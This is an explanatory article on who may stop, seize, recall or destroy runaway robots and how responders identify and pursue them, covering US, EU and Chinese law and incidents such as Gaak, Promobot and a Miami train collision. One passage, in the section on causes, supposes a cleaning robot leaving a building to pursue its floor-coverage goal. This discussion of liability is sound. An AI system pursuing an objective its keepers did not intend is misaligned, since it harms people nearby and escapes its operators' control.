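# Runaway robots: who may pursue, stop, seize, recall or destroy them

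## What a runaway robot is and which powers apply to it

A runaway robot is a machine that moves by itself and that the person responsible for it cannot effectively control. It might be a delivery robot rolling into traffic, a driverless car that does not pull over, or a drone drifting towards an airport. No single authority in the United States or the European Union deals with all such machines. The operator, meaning the person or company running the machine at the time, is usually the first who can stop it. Police act when people are in immediate danger. Regulators deal with whole models and rarely with one machine, and courts decide whether an owner loses a machine permanently.

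The authority to stop a runaway robot and the ability to do it often belong to different people. A police officer at the scene may have the right to halt the robot but not know how. The manufacturer may be able to halt it from another continent if someone alerts the company and the network still works.

"Robot" has no settled legal definition. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, uses the computer scientists' formula "sense, think, act", according to the Strauss Center's event note *Robots in American Law* (2016). American courts have often used looser definitions. Calo reviewed more than 200 cases from about 60 years. *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), Hallie Siegel's summary of the study for Robohub, describes a case in which jurors compared two dictionaries. A 1958 Webster's defined a robot as any device that does what people ordinarily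 do, or that seems to work with almost human intelligence. Funk & Wagnalls defined it as an automaton that does hard work "mechanically and heartlessly". A drone that a person flies entirely by hand might fail Calo's test but could still fall on a crowd, so "moves by itself" has to mean that it moves under its own power, whether software or a distant person steers it.

Control is the harder part of the definition. An American court had to decide what counts as control through a robot after a salvage company, Columbus-America Discovery Group, sent an underwater robot to a shipwreck nearly a mile and a half down and asked for the right to keep rivals away. According to Robohub, the court accepted a form of "telepossession" with four elements: the company had located the wreck, had live images of it, had a robot beside it that could manipulate objects, and intended to exercise control. Although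 the case concerned possession of a wreck, these elements apply fairly well to runaway robots. An operator who no longer receives the robot's camera images, or whose commands no longer reach it, has lost effective control even if they still hold the remote.

### Causes, and who answers for them

Three parties may be answerable for a runaway robot. The owner holds title to the machine. The operator runs it at the time and may be neither its owner nor its maker. The manufacturer built it or sold it under its own name, and may supply software and keep a network connection to it for years after the sale. One company can be all three, as when a firm tests its own prototype.

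Who is responsible for a runaway robot depends largely on why it got away. If the cause was a mechanical or software fault, the manufacturer is probably responsible if the defect existed when the robot was sold, and the owner or operator if somebody skipped maintenance or ignored an update.

A lost link, the loss of the radio or network connection between machine and operator, is a different matter. Connections often drop and a competent designer plans for it, so what matters is how the machine responded. An automated vehicle should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state it can reach by itself after a failure, such as parked at the kerb. The manufacturer should have to explain why a vehicle had no such fallback, and an operator who knowingly sent a drone out of radio range should have to explain that decision.

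An outsider who hacks into a robot commits a crime. The hacker may be hard to find and unable to pay, so anyone injured will probably also ask whether the manufacturer secured the robot adequately and whether the operator left a default password in place.

Misuse fits the definition least well, since somebody is controlling the machine, but improperly. The robot may be working exactly as its designers intended. Investigators then focus on the person at the controls. In Cologne in October 2026, for example, police confiscated a humanoid robot and looked into whether young men had been steering it, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026).

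The most awkward cause is software that pursues a goal its keeper did not intend. Suppose a cleaning robot, trained to cover as much floor as it can, goes out through an open door because there is more floor outside. No part has broken, no outsider has interfered and nobody is steering. Calo (2015) argued that robots raise distinct legal issues partly because they can do physical harm and accomplish tasks in ways that nobody can anticipate. Fault-based liability usually depends on what somebody should have foreseen, so it is hardest to apply in this kind of case.

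The cause of a runaway hardly matters in the first few minutes. An officer at the kerb cannot tell a hacked robot from a faulty one, and the case for halting a machine that is about to hit someone is the same either way. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody has to pay for the harm, a prosecutor considers charges, and a regulator needs to know whether all machines of that model have the same problem. The exception is when a person is steering the robot from nearby, because the quickest way to stop it may be to tell that person to stop.

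### The robot is property

Whatever the cause, the robot itself is not legally responsible. American law treats robots as property without the legal status to sue or be sued, as Michalski (2018) explained in *How to Sue a Robot*, so a person harmed by a robot has to sue its owner. Depending on the cause, the operator or manufacturer may also be a defendant. No one can arrest, charge or punish a robot in the legal sense either. After police in Macau led a humanoid robot away and warned the man operating it, people joked online in March 2026 that officers had "arrested" the robot, as Arora (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot "arrested" after frightening elderly woman in Macau*.

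Property status also limits what officials may do. Although the robot has no rights, an officer who takes or breaks it interferes with its owner's property rights and needs a legal ground to do so.

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which gives a later count, adds Tennessee and lists bills in twelve states since 2022. The motives are mixed and include religious belief. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill had a motive that bears directly on runaway machines, which was to keep companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Ohio's House Bill 469, still pending in June 2026, would bar AI systems from owning property and make their human owners or developers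 responsible for harm, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

These laws change very little today for a robot loose in the street, because it was already property. Rost objects to their longer-term effect, since none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or a mechanism for scientific review. Rost argues that a renewable ten-year limit would address the worry about liability just as well.

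California took a more direct approach that does not involve legal personhood. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence from pleading that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule has applied since 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical surroundings, which probably includes any robot that plans its own path. It would not cover a purely mechanical machine with a snapped brake cable, but the maker of such a machine could not blame autonomy anyway.

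The section leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and these may prove significant. A developer cannot defend itself by blaming the robot, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the robot did. If Calo is right about how these systems behave, that will sometimes be true. It is unclear how much weight a court would give this argument when the developer chose to sell a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict.

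Michalski thinks that treating robots purely as property will not last. American courts once looked through a corporation to its owners for many procedural purposes, but over time came to treat it as an artificial person that could sue and be sued. The treatment of robots might change similarly. Michalski considers existing models, including employee, subsidiary, child and animal, finds that none fits, and proposes a new category of litigant that borrows selectively from each, partly to spare injured people needless costs and procedural hurdles.

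Unless the same reform also required insurance or a compensation fund, a victim could win a judgment against a robot with no money and collect only its scrap value, while the company that ran it owed nothing. This is roughly what worried the Oklahoma sponsor, and on this point the legislators seem to have the stronger argument.

### Stopping, seizing, recalling and destroying

Officials, companies and newspapers tend to run together four powers that have different holders and different legal effects.

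Stopping a robot halts its movement without changing who owns it or has custody of it. An emergency stop is a control on the machine that halts it at once, so somebody has to get close enough to reach it. A remote stop is a command sent over a network that halts or disables the machine. It works from any distance but needs a connection, and a failed connection may be why the machine got away.

When officials seize a machine, they take custody of it for safety or as evidence, but the owner keeps title and can ask for it back. Forfeiture is a legal order, normally made by a court, that ends the owner's title because of how somebody used the machine.

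In a recall, a manufacturer corrects, replaces or takes back a whole product line that users already have. A recall may be voluntary or ordered, and a software update can be one. In the EU, a market surveillance authority, a national office that checks products on sale, can order a recall. American regulators sometimes go through the courts. In 1977, for example, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission announced in its *Warning issued on automatic baseball pitching machines* that its staff would prepare a complaint seeking the recall of about 5,000 machines with dangerous throwing arms.

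Destruction is the only step that can't be undone. Owners may destroy their own robot, subject to rules on waste and evidence. Anyone else needs a court order, a statute or a real emergency. The usual justification in an emergency is necessity, a legal defence for damaging someone else's property to prevent a greater harm. The defence is raised only afterwards, when the owner complains, so nobody can be sure beforehand that it will succeed.

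American counter-drone law uses the word "mitigation" for disrupting, taking control of, seizing, disabling or destroying a drone, but not for detecting it or warning its operator. The term covers acts that the law treats quite separately for robots on the ground. An officer who is allowed to push a delivery robot out of the road may not be allowed to interfere with a drone in the same way.

| Power | Legal effect | Who normally holds it |
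|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the machine; ownership and custody do not change | Operator; manufacturer, if it has a remote stop; police, where there is immediate danger |
| Seize | Puts the machine in official custody; the owner keeps title | Police and other authorised officials, sometimes only with a warrant |
| Recall | Corrects, replaces or takes back a whole model | Manufacturer; a regulator or court can order it |
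| Destroy | Ends the machine's existence | Owner; a court or authorised regulator; police or authorised agencies in an emergency |

Having one of these powers does not confer the others. Pushing a robot out of traffic does not give an officer the right to keep it, and a product recall does not by itself move a robot blocking a junction.

### Two early "escapes": Gaak and Promobot

On 19 June 2002 a small robot named Gaak got out of the Magna science centre in Rotherham, in northern England. It was one of 12 robots in a "survival of the fittest" exhibition, where visitors watched them compete and learn. According to Noel Sharkey, the professor in charge, whose account appears in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002), he had taken Gaak out of the arena, put it in a makeshift paddock and turned away. Fifteen minutes later the paddock was empty. Gaak had gone down an access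 slope and out through the front door to the main entrance of the car park, where a visitor nearly drove over it.

Higgens writes that the robot forced its way out of the paddock. In another report from that week, a news item in Times Higher Education's *Businesses set to determine college courses*, the two-foot machine crept along a barrier until it found a gap. Nobody seems to have been watching, so both versions are presumably reconstructions, though the motorist confirmed where the trip ended. The gap is the more ordinary explanation, because a machine that steers along obstacles until the way is clear will sooner or later get out of an improvised pen, even without any wish to leave.

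*Escape of the Gaak*, a later University of Oxford blog post on the ethics of war, describes the robot continuing across the car park to the M1 motorway and uses its trip to illustrate how unpredictable learning machines are. Neither report from 2002 has it reaching a motorway. Sharkey did say at the time that the robot's ability to find its way out had surprised everyone, but also called the machines "perfectly harmless".

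Promobot, a wheeled robot built to greet customers and play advertising messages, made news in June 2016 when it got out onto a street in the Russian city of Perm. BBC News' *Russian 'runaway robot' causes traffic jam*, citing local media, reports that engineers were teaching it to move around independently when one of them forgot to shut a gate. The robot travelled about 50 metres to the street, where its battery ran out. Russian television said it was loose for about 40 minutes, while NDTV reported that it blocked traffic for about an hour. The company's co-founder, Oleg Kivokurtsev, told Dormehl in *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets* that there was "a small traffic jam" and one call to the police.

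Some Russian media suspected a publicity stunt from the start. BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt* makes the fullest case for that. The robot's screen was lit in pictures that supposedly showed it with a dead battery. In earlier videos it had managed about one mile an hour on very smooth floors, yet the alley to the street had kerbs an inch or two high. The company quickly published a polished account with "bystander" photographs stripped of their metadata, although earlier pictures on the same blog still had theirs. The post ended by promoting the robot's next version.

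Some of these points are stronger than others. A robot's motors can fail while its screen still has power, and at one mile an hour it would cover 50 metres in less than two minutes, so it could get that far unnoticed. The kerbs and the photographs are harder to explain away. BGR's writer concedes that none of it is proof, and the escape is best treated as doubtful.

Either way, video shows a traffic officer standing guard in the road beside the robot until a man, presumably from the company, wheeled it off. BGR found even this suspicious, since the officers could have moved the machine to the kerb and reopened the lane. Perhaps so, but an officer who does not know what a strange machine weighs, or whether it will start moving again, has some reason to keep people away and wait for its operator.

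## Identifying the machine and the authority responsible for it

Waiting for the operator, as the traffic officer in Perm apparently did, works only if somebody knows who the operator is. A responder has to find out what kind of machine the robot is, whose it is, whether anyone is steering it and how to reach that person. The responder needs to know the kind of machine first, because American and European laws set separate identification rules for cars, drones and delivery robots, and often set none for other robots.

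It can be hard to tell whether anyone is controlling a robot. A delivery robot may have a person watching through its cameras from another city, while a hobby drone's pilot is usually nearby and a humanoid's operator may be in the crowd with a handset. It is worth looking around for an operator and trying to talk to the robot, since some robots have a microphone and a speaker.

A driverless car is the easiest machine to trace. It has an ordinary number plate and a vehicle identification number, so police can quickly look up the registered owner. But the owner may be a leasing company that does not operate the car, and vehicle registers do not normally list the control room's phone number. California addresses this by requiring companies to keep a phone line for emergency responders.

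### Drones and Remote ID

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires Americans to register any drone they fly for work, and any drone over 0.55 pounds (250 grams) they fly for fun. The owner must mark the registration number on the outside of the drone. According to the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2024), these drones must also use Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity, location and altitude by radio, along with the position of the control station or take-off point.

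The FAA's rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), distinguishes drones with built-in Remote ID from those with an add-on broadcast module. Built-in equipment sends the controller's position, which leads police to the pilot. A module sends the takeoff location instead, and the pilot may have left it by the time anyone arrives.

The broadcast contains no name or address, and only the FAA and law enforcement can match it to a person. They use a lookup tool called DiSCVR, which connects broadcasts with registration and airspace authorisation records, as McNabb (2026) reported in *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight*. According to the FAA, an officer can enter the serial number, taken from the broadcast or the manufacturer's marking on the drone, or the registration number that the owner put on it. The tool can therefore help identify a grounded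 drone with a flat battery. But the Department of Homeland Security controls access for outside police forces, so an officer without an account has to find a colleague who has one.

Many police officers may not know about Remote ID. GAO's *Drones*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the state, local and tribal forces it contacted knew little about it or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was still developing its registration lookup at the time, so practice may have improved since.

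A missing signal does not prove that a flight is illegal. FLYING lists exceptions for recreational drones under 0.55 pounds, for some research and home-built drones, and for flights within the pilot's sight at FAA-recognised sites. The transmitter may also have failed, or the pilot may have switched it off. Police can use other detection equipment, but some of it reads the signals between drone and controller, which may count as unlawful interception. The Justice Department has clarified which detection technologies comply with surveillance laws, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*.

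The European Union registers most drone operators rather than individual drones. An operator gets one number, valid in every member state, and puts it on each drone. Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it is lighter but has a camera and is not a toy. European Remote ID includes the operator's number, so it gives police a link to the person or company as well as to the drone.

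### Plates on delivery robots

American states that have passed laws on delivery robots, which the statutes usually call personal delivery devices, tend to require a marker with a number and contact details, but they differ on whose details it must show. Arizona Legislature's *28-1226. Equipment* and Louisiana Legislature's *§210.5. Personal delivery device equipment* require the owner's. Iowa Legislature's *321O.6 Equipment* requires those of the business operating the robot. Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* requires a plate with a name, contact information and a unique number.

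Iowa's choice of the operator as the contact is better for an emergency. If a finance company owns the robot and another firm runs it, the owner cannot stop it. Even in Iowa, though, "contact information" could mean an email address or an office phone that nobody answers at night.

Maryland does not require registration, but a robot must display a unique number, a means of identifying the operator and, if the operator acts for a company, contact information, according to Justia's *2022 Maryland Statutes* (2022). The state also collects emergency response plans from operators. Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices* lists what the plans should contain, including how to disable the robot and any special firefighting needs, and publishes the plans for local emergency services. Responders who have read a plan beforehand will find it more useful at the scene than the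 operator's name.

Washington State's system looks better suited to issuing fines than to identifying a robot quickly. Each robot carries the responsible party's details so that police can mail a ticket, which the court handles much like a parking fine. The state's licensing department also keeps forms listing each robot's identifier, but they contain personal information, so cities must make a public disclosure request to see them (Association of Washington Cities, 2019). If the details have been removed from the robot, the forms would be of little immediate help to an officer.

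The EU has no common identification plate for delivery robots, so whether and how they must be marked depends on national traffic law and local permits. EU product law requires manufacturers to mark machinery with their name and address, the model and any serial number. Those details identify the manufacturer, which may have sold the robot years ago.

### Humanoids and other robots

A humanoid robot on an American pavement may not need an identifying plate. State delivery-robot laws usually define the robots they cover as machines that carry goods, so they would probably not apply to a humanoid that someone has taken out to entertain passers-by. No federal rule requires a mark showing who owns or operates it. The legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo have proposed identity chips for robots. Without a chip or plate, a responder has only the brand name, any serial number and the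 label that American rules require for radio equipment, which may name only the company that made the Wi-Fi module.

China has gone furthest towards a general system. In May 2026 a standards committee under its industry ministry launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character code. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) reports that two characters identify the country, four the manufacturer, six the model and 17 the individual robot. Anyone who scans the code with a phone can see the manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026).

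The code does not identify the owner or operator. An officer who scanned it would know whom to call about the design but not who had brought the robot into the square. The platform is meant to track each robot through sale, use and recycling, so it might eventually provide that person's name if police can search it.

Reports differ on whether the code is compulsory. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) described a "no code, no market access" rule for all humanoids sold or deployed in China. A few days later, Guangming Daily wrote that mandatory standards were still in preparation and that only group standards, which are voluntary and issued by industry associations, existed so far. The later account probably describes the law more accurately. More than 28,000 robots had codes by then, but Chinese companies made over 40,000 humanoids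 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional dependence* (2026).

*工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, describes a draft rule the industry ministry published in November 2026 that would extend codes to every kind of robot. The manufacturer would put a permanent code on each robot before it left the factory, in digital, machine-readable and human-readable form, and file the code on a central platform within 20 working days. For robots already sold, the manufacturer would file its own serial numbers. The human-readable form matters most to responders, because they can read it even when the robot has no power and their phones have no signal.

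The technical standard behind the draft is nominally voluntary but becomes binding in practice once an administrative rule cites it, as the technology site IT之家 explained in *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026). The ministry accepted comments until 5 December. That same week it proposed developing a mandatory standard for humanoids that would include a unique, tamper-proof identifier.

In guidelines of 30 November, China's science ministry said robots should carry markers that prominently show they are robots, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). This would help a police officer tell that a very lifelike humanoid is a robot, but not whose it is.

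Chinese companies shipped more than 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, by Guangming Daily's figures, so coded robots will probably turn up abroad. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* expresses doubt that foreign governments would join a scheme that gives the Chinese state continuous access. But police in Ohio or Lyon could read the manufacturer's code off the casing without their government joining, as long as somebody published a list of what the codes mean.

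### Who is responsible in each place

A machine's location usually determines who arrives first, while its type has more influence on who regulates it. The table shows the usual arrangement, which varies among states, cities and EU countries.

| Place | Who responds | US regulator | EU regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Local police | State legislature and transport department; city, where state law allows | National traffic authority; municipality |
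| Public road | Local police or highway patrol | State motor vehicle department for permission to drive; National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for vehicle safety | National vehicle approval and traffic authorities |
| Airspace | Police look for the pilot; specially authorised officers may act against the drone | FAA | National aviation authority, under EU rules |
| Workplace | Employer's staff; fire and ambulance services if someone is hurt | Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or the state's equivalent | National labour inspectorate |
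| Private land | Occupier; police if there is danger or a crime | Consumer Product Safety Commission, for household robots | Market surveillance authority |
| Airport | Airport staff and police, with air traffic control | FAA for flight and airfield safety; Transportation Security Administration for security | National aviation and security authorities |

A machine can move from one row to another within seconds. When a warehouse robot rolls out through the gate, the workplace inspector still has an interest in how it got out, but the police have to deal with the traffic. A drone over a garden is in airspace that the FAA regulates, but once it lands, the occupier and the local police have to deal with it. Florida gives delivery robots on pavements the rights and duties of pedestrians and also requires them to yield to human pedestrians, but this does not help a police officer if the robot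 cannot understand spoken orders.

The airspace row needs the most care because arriving first does not give an officer authority to interfere. Since July 2026, American state and local officers can qualify at two levels, the lower for detecting drones and warning their operators and the higher for mitigation. An officer with only the lower certificate may not disable or seize a drone under these powers, even in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule On State And Local Counter-Drone Authority* (2026).

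### Crossing a city, state or national border

An American police officer's powers often end at the city or county line, although some states let officers act statewide and neighbouring forces commonly sign mutual-aid agreements. An officer in fresh pursuit, which means following a suspect without unreasonable delay, may also cross the line and make the arrest there. Many states have adopted the Uniform Act on Fresh Pursuit, which gives officers who pursue a suspected felon from another state the same power of arrest as local officers. The arresting officer must then take the suspect before a local judge.

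Fresh pursuit rules apply to people, so they give an officer no clear authority to follow an unattended robot into the next state and seize it. If somebody is using the robot to commit a serious crime, the officer may pursue that person, who could be miles from the robot.

American courts also let police enter private property without a warrant to protect someone from serious injury. That exception removes the need for a warrant but does not alone extend the officer's jurisdiction. The legally safest course is to alert the neighbouring force and keep the machine in sight until a local officer takes over. A court would be unlikely to fault an officer who crossed the boundary by a few steps to pull a robot out of traffic, but the justification would be necessity or a mutual-aid agreement rather than the warrant exception.

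European rules have the same limitation. The Schengen Convention of 1990 lets police continue chasing a person across a land border if they caught that person committing certain offences or the person has escaped from custody. Police must contact the other country's authorities by the time they cross, and stop if told to. The conditions for a chase don't fit an unattended robot. Some neighbouring countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, have separate treaties that let police cross to avert an immediate danger to life, which would suit a runaway machine much better.

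State lines matter less for drones because the FAA's rules apply nationwide, but national borders still matter. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, forbids pilotless aircraft from flying over another country without that country's special authorisation. A drone that drifts across a border after losing its control link has no such authorisation, and police there may not find its serial number in their own register.

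The operator may also be abroad while the machine stays in one place. This matters little if the control room staff cooperate. If they refuse, local police cannot go in and compel them, because a state needs another state's consent to enforce its laws there. The police still have power over the robot, and their government can act against any permit or office the company has in the country, which is often enough to make the company respond. If the operator is a private individual, prosecutors would have to ask the other state for evidence and perhaps extradition, which can take months or years.

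Machinery may be sold in the EU only if a business established there takes responsibility for certain compliance tasks, and that business's contact details must accompany the product. This gives regulators a contact within the EU, but it may not help police during an incident, since the business could be an importer with no means of stopping the robot.

### A delivery robot on the railway

Suppose the city of Ashton has licensed a delivery company, and one evening one of its robots loses its connection, rolls into neighboring Milford and stops on a level crossing. Both cities are invented, but the American arrangements are real.

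The first call should go to the railway, which controls the trains. A blue sign at the crossing gives an emergency number and a code that identifies the crossing. The second call should go to 911, and the caller should say "Milford", because a mobile call near a boundary can reach the wrong city's call centre. If nobody can find the blue sign, the first call should go to 911, whose staff contact the railway. The third call should go to the robot's operator, using the number on the plate if the caller can read it without stepping onto the track. Two people can make the calls at once.

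When a Coco Robotics robot got stuck on railway tracks in Miami on 15 January 2026, an Uber Eats driver seems to have turned first to its operator. A witness said in The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* that the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes and that the driver had contacted the company. A passenger train hit the robot within minutes of that call, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. Nobody was hurt. The company blamed a rare hardware failure. It also said that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time, so its staff may have known about the problem before the driver called.

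Neither outlet mentions a call to the railway. A contact plate only helps people identify and reach the owner. The driver had done both, but the robot was still destroyed. A train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop, so it is too late to act once the train's driver can see the robot.

In the invented case, Milford's police can close the road, but they should not go onto the track until the railway confirms that it has stopped the trains. The railway controls the land, and railways often have their own police, who would normally decide with Milford's officers how to move the robot. Ashton can suspend the company's licence but has no authority at the crossing. Because Milford never licensed the company, Milford's responders may have no instructions for disabling the robot unless the state publishes them, as Maryland does.

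It is less clear whether the robot broke any rule by being in Milford. Florida's statute lets such robots use pavements and crossings throughout the state, subject to a provision on local powers. In other places, each city decides. The Federal Railroad Administration regulates the railway but does not license the robot.

It is also unclear who had a duty to make the first call. The operator probably knew the robot's last position better than anyone, but the marking laws in Arizona, Iowa and Louisiana require it only to provide a marker, not to warn a railway. Washington requires companies to report incidents to local police and the licensing department, but a report made after the collision would have been too late to prevent it.

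## Deciding whether to chase it, on foot, by car or with a police drone

An officer who encounters a runaway robot cannot always wait for its operator to respond. Police would probably follow the robot, but current American guidance would rarely justify chasing it at speed. Police normally chase a vehicle to catch its driver, and a runaway robot may not have one. The case for a chase is strongest when the robot is heavy, people are in its path and nobody can reach the operator.

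### Evading police takes a driver

*California Vehicle Code section 2800.1* makes it a crime for a person operating a motor vehicle to "willfully" flee a pursuing police vehicle with intent to evade it. The maximum sentence is a year in county jail. The offense applies only if the police car has distinctive markings, shows a red lamp to the front and sounds its siren as reasonably necessary, and the officer is in uniform. The driver must also have seen the lamp or been in a position where they reasonably should have seen it.

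A machine with nobody at the controls cannot commit the offence of fleeing the police, because it is not a person and has no intent. The company that runs it has not committed the offence either, unless somebody there knew about the police car and chose to keep the machine going. A remote operator who sees a police car's red lamp on a camera feed and steers away comes much closer to committing it. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that someone at a desk in another city was operating a motor vehicle, and a small pavement robot might not count as one.

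The section covers pursuit by car and by bicycle but not on foot. An officer on a bicycle has to shout, give a hand signal and sound a horn of at least 115 decibels, and the driver must be aware of the order or have reason to be. British law has a similar gap, because section 163 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires "a person driving" to stop for a constable in uniform.

American police may deal with a hazard on the road without suspecting anyone of a crime, but most pursuit policies assume there is a suspect.

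### How police weigh a chase

*Vehicular Pursuits* (2023) is the most detailed national guidance. The Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, wrote it with support from the federal justice and transport departments. It recommends a chase only when the suspect has committed a violent crime and would pose an imminent threat if left at large. That threat must come from the suspect's crimes, not from how they drive while fleeing. The guide advises officers not to chase someone they can identify and safely arrest later, and to drop back once they can track the vehicle by drone, helicopter or GPS.

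This guidance is not binding, and states and departments write their own rules. Connecticut generally limits chases to violent crimes and circumstances that require a prompt arrest. In 2025, its officers ended 80% of their pursuits early, according to Police1's *Conn. police terminated 80% of pursuits early due to restrictions in 2025* (2026).

The caution comes from the number of deaths. *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023* (Hendrix, Martin and colleagues, 2026) counted 6,352 deaths in pursuit crashes over those 15 years, or about 423 a year. The worst year was 2022, when the federal count was 577, according to Denver7's *Police chase deaths reach record highs in the US*. The true numbers are probably higher. The San Francisco Chronicle found 662 deaths from 2017 to 2021 that were missing from the federal pursuit data, partly because the data exclude cases such as deliberate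 ramming by an officer.

The benefits of chases are less clear. New York's police went from about 8 pursuits a month to more than 160 between 2022 and early 2025. Collisions rose in proportion, but the criminologists John Hall and Justin Nix found no credible evidence that crime fell, according to the analyst Jeff Asher's *New Research Highlights the Cost of Police Pursuits*. In Milwaukee, nearly a third of the 970 pursuits in 2025 ended in a crash, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police pursuit policy; city leaders push for more changes*. Nine people died, including six who had no part in the chases.

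Supporters of police chases worry that more drivers will flee if they learn that officers give up. The Police Executive Research Forum cites research that found no significant increase in fleeing. Either way, the worry hardly applies to a faulty robot, because police cannot deter it by chasing other robots.

### Applying the tests to a robot

Following a runaway robot is usually not a pursuit under the forum's definition, which requires a driver who refuses to stop and takes action to avoid capture. Following a human driver who ignores the signal to pull over but obeys every other traffic law is not a pursuit either. Officers may follow such a driver briefly, to note the number plate and other details. A driverless car that carries on at a legal speed because its software has not recognised the police car looks much the same to the officers following it.

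A department could therefore reasonably decide that its pursuit policy does not apply to an empty machine. Its officers would then have no instructions, and perhaps no legal protection. California gives police agencies immunity from some lawsuits over pursuit crashes if they adopt a written policy and train every officer on it each year, according to California POST's *California Law Enforcement Vehicle Pursuit Guidelines* (2022). The immunity covers collisions involving a vehicle that a suspected lawbreaker is operating, so it may not protect an agency whose officers were chasing a driverless vehicle.

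Police usually have little need to catch a runaway robot immediately. No suspect escapes if an officer lets a delivery robot go, and the operator's fleet system may report its position every few seconds, so police can collect it when it stops. But a robot that has lost its link may have stopped reporting its position, or a hacker may have turned the reports off. If somebody used the robot in a crime, its cameras and memory may also hold evidence that police want to secure before anyone can erase it.

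A frightened driver often becomes more dangerous during a chase. In April 2026, police in Fort Worth, Texas, chased a car for driving without headlights, and it hit several other vehicles before a final crash killed its driver, according to Associated Press' *Police car chases result in 8 deaths around US* (2026). About three-quarters of offenders in the research that the forum cites said they would slow down once they felt safe, which in town meant about two blocks without police lights or sirens. So police can sometimes make a fleeing driver less dangerous by ending the chase. This will not work on a robot with a stuck throttle, but the robot also will not panic if they keep chasing it, unless a person is steering it and can see them.

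Most robots have no occupants, the group most often killed when police chase a vehicle. Occupants of the fleeing vehicle made up 65% of deaths in pursuit crashes between 1996 and 2015, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Police Vehicle Pursuits, 2012-2013*. About a third of those killed were uninvolved motorists or bystanders. Chasing a robot by car still puts these people at risk because the police car can hit them. Andre Craig, a 57-year-old in Fort Worth, died when an officer chasing a stolen vehicle ran a red light and hit his car, Denver7 reported.

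Sirens and shouted orders may have no effect on the robot. In June 2026 a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove up to an armed police operation in Chandler, Arizona, and stayed there when officers told it to turn round. *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) reports that police called the company, whose technician took the robot away. DoorDash said the robot had behaved as intended by stopping and waiting. That is a sensible response for a confused robot on an ordinary street, but a poor one outside a house where police are about to set off a stun grenade. In 2022 another delivery robot crossed a police cordon in Los Angeles without stopping, according to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!*.

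### When a chase is justified

If a driverless lorry is heading down a hill towards a street market and the company's emergency line is busy, a patrol car that gets ahead of the lorry can clear the next junction and warn people to move. Following at a distance would do little to prevent a collision. People will understand a siren even if the lorry does not respond to it. This case comes close to an exception that the Police Executive Research Forum allows for reckless drivers who pose an "imminent, egregious hazard". The forum tells officers to ask whether a pursuit makes the situation better or worse. Chasing a fleeing driver often makes it worse, but getting ahead of the lorry may well make it better.

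Driving fast to catch up with the machine gains very little unless the officers can safely do something useful when they reach it. They might be able to warn people, close a road or slow the vehicle from the front, as California officers did with a Tesla in 2018. The forum advises against ramming, roadblocks and boxing in a fleeing vehicle, though it accepts boxing in one that has stopped or nearly stopped.

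For a small pavement robot, following at a distance is nearly always better than chasing by car. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* describes a Serve Robotics robot that went straight through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, without hurting anyone. A speeding patrol car is far heavier and could do much more damage. It also cannot follow a robot through a gap between bollards or along a footpath. The forum discourages chasing motorcycles partly for this reason.

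An officer who follows the robot can keep reporting its position to the dispatcher, keep people back and wait for the operator. A GPS tag would help if the robot's own tracking has failed. Some police cars can fire a sticky GPS tag at a vehicle ahead, and Hendrix and colleagues cite field trials in which tagging led to an arrest about 80% of the time without injuries or property damage. Those trials involved people in cars, but a tag should stick to a delivery robot just as well if it hits a flat panel.

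### How far it gets in a minute

Whether an officer can follow a robot on foot depends almost entirely on its type. A pavement robot might travel at 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace, although some newer ones are considerably faster. Dot, which uses roads and cycle lanes, can reach 32 km/h, according to La Nación. The table compares both speeds with that of an officer jogging at 12 km/h.

| | In 10 seconds | In 1 minute | In 5 minutes |
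|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot, 6 km/h | 17 m | 100 m | 500 m |
| Officer jogging, 12 km/h | 33 m | 200 m | 1 km |
| Road-going robot, 32 km/h | 89 m | about 530 m | about 2.7 km |

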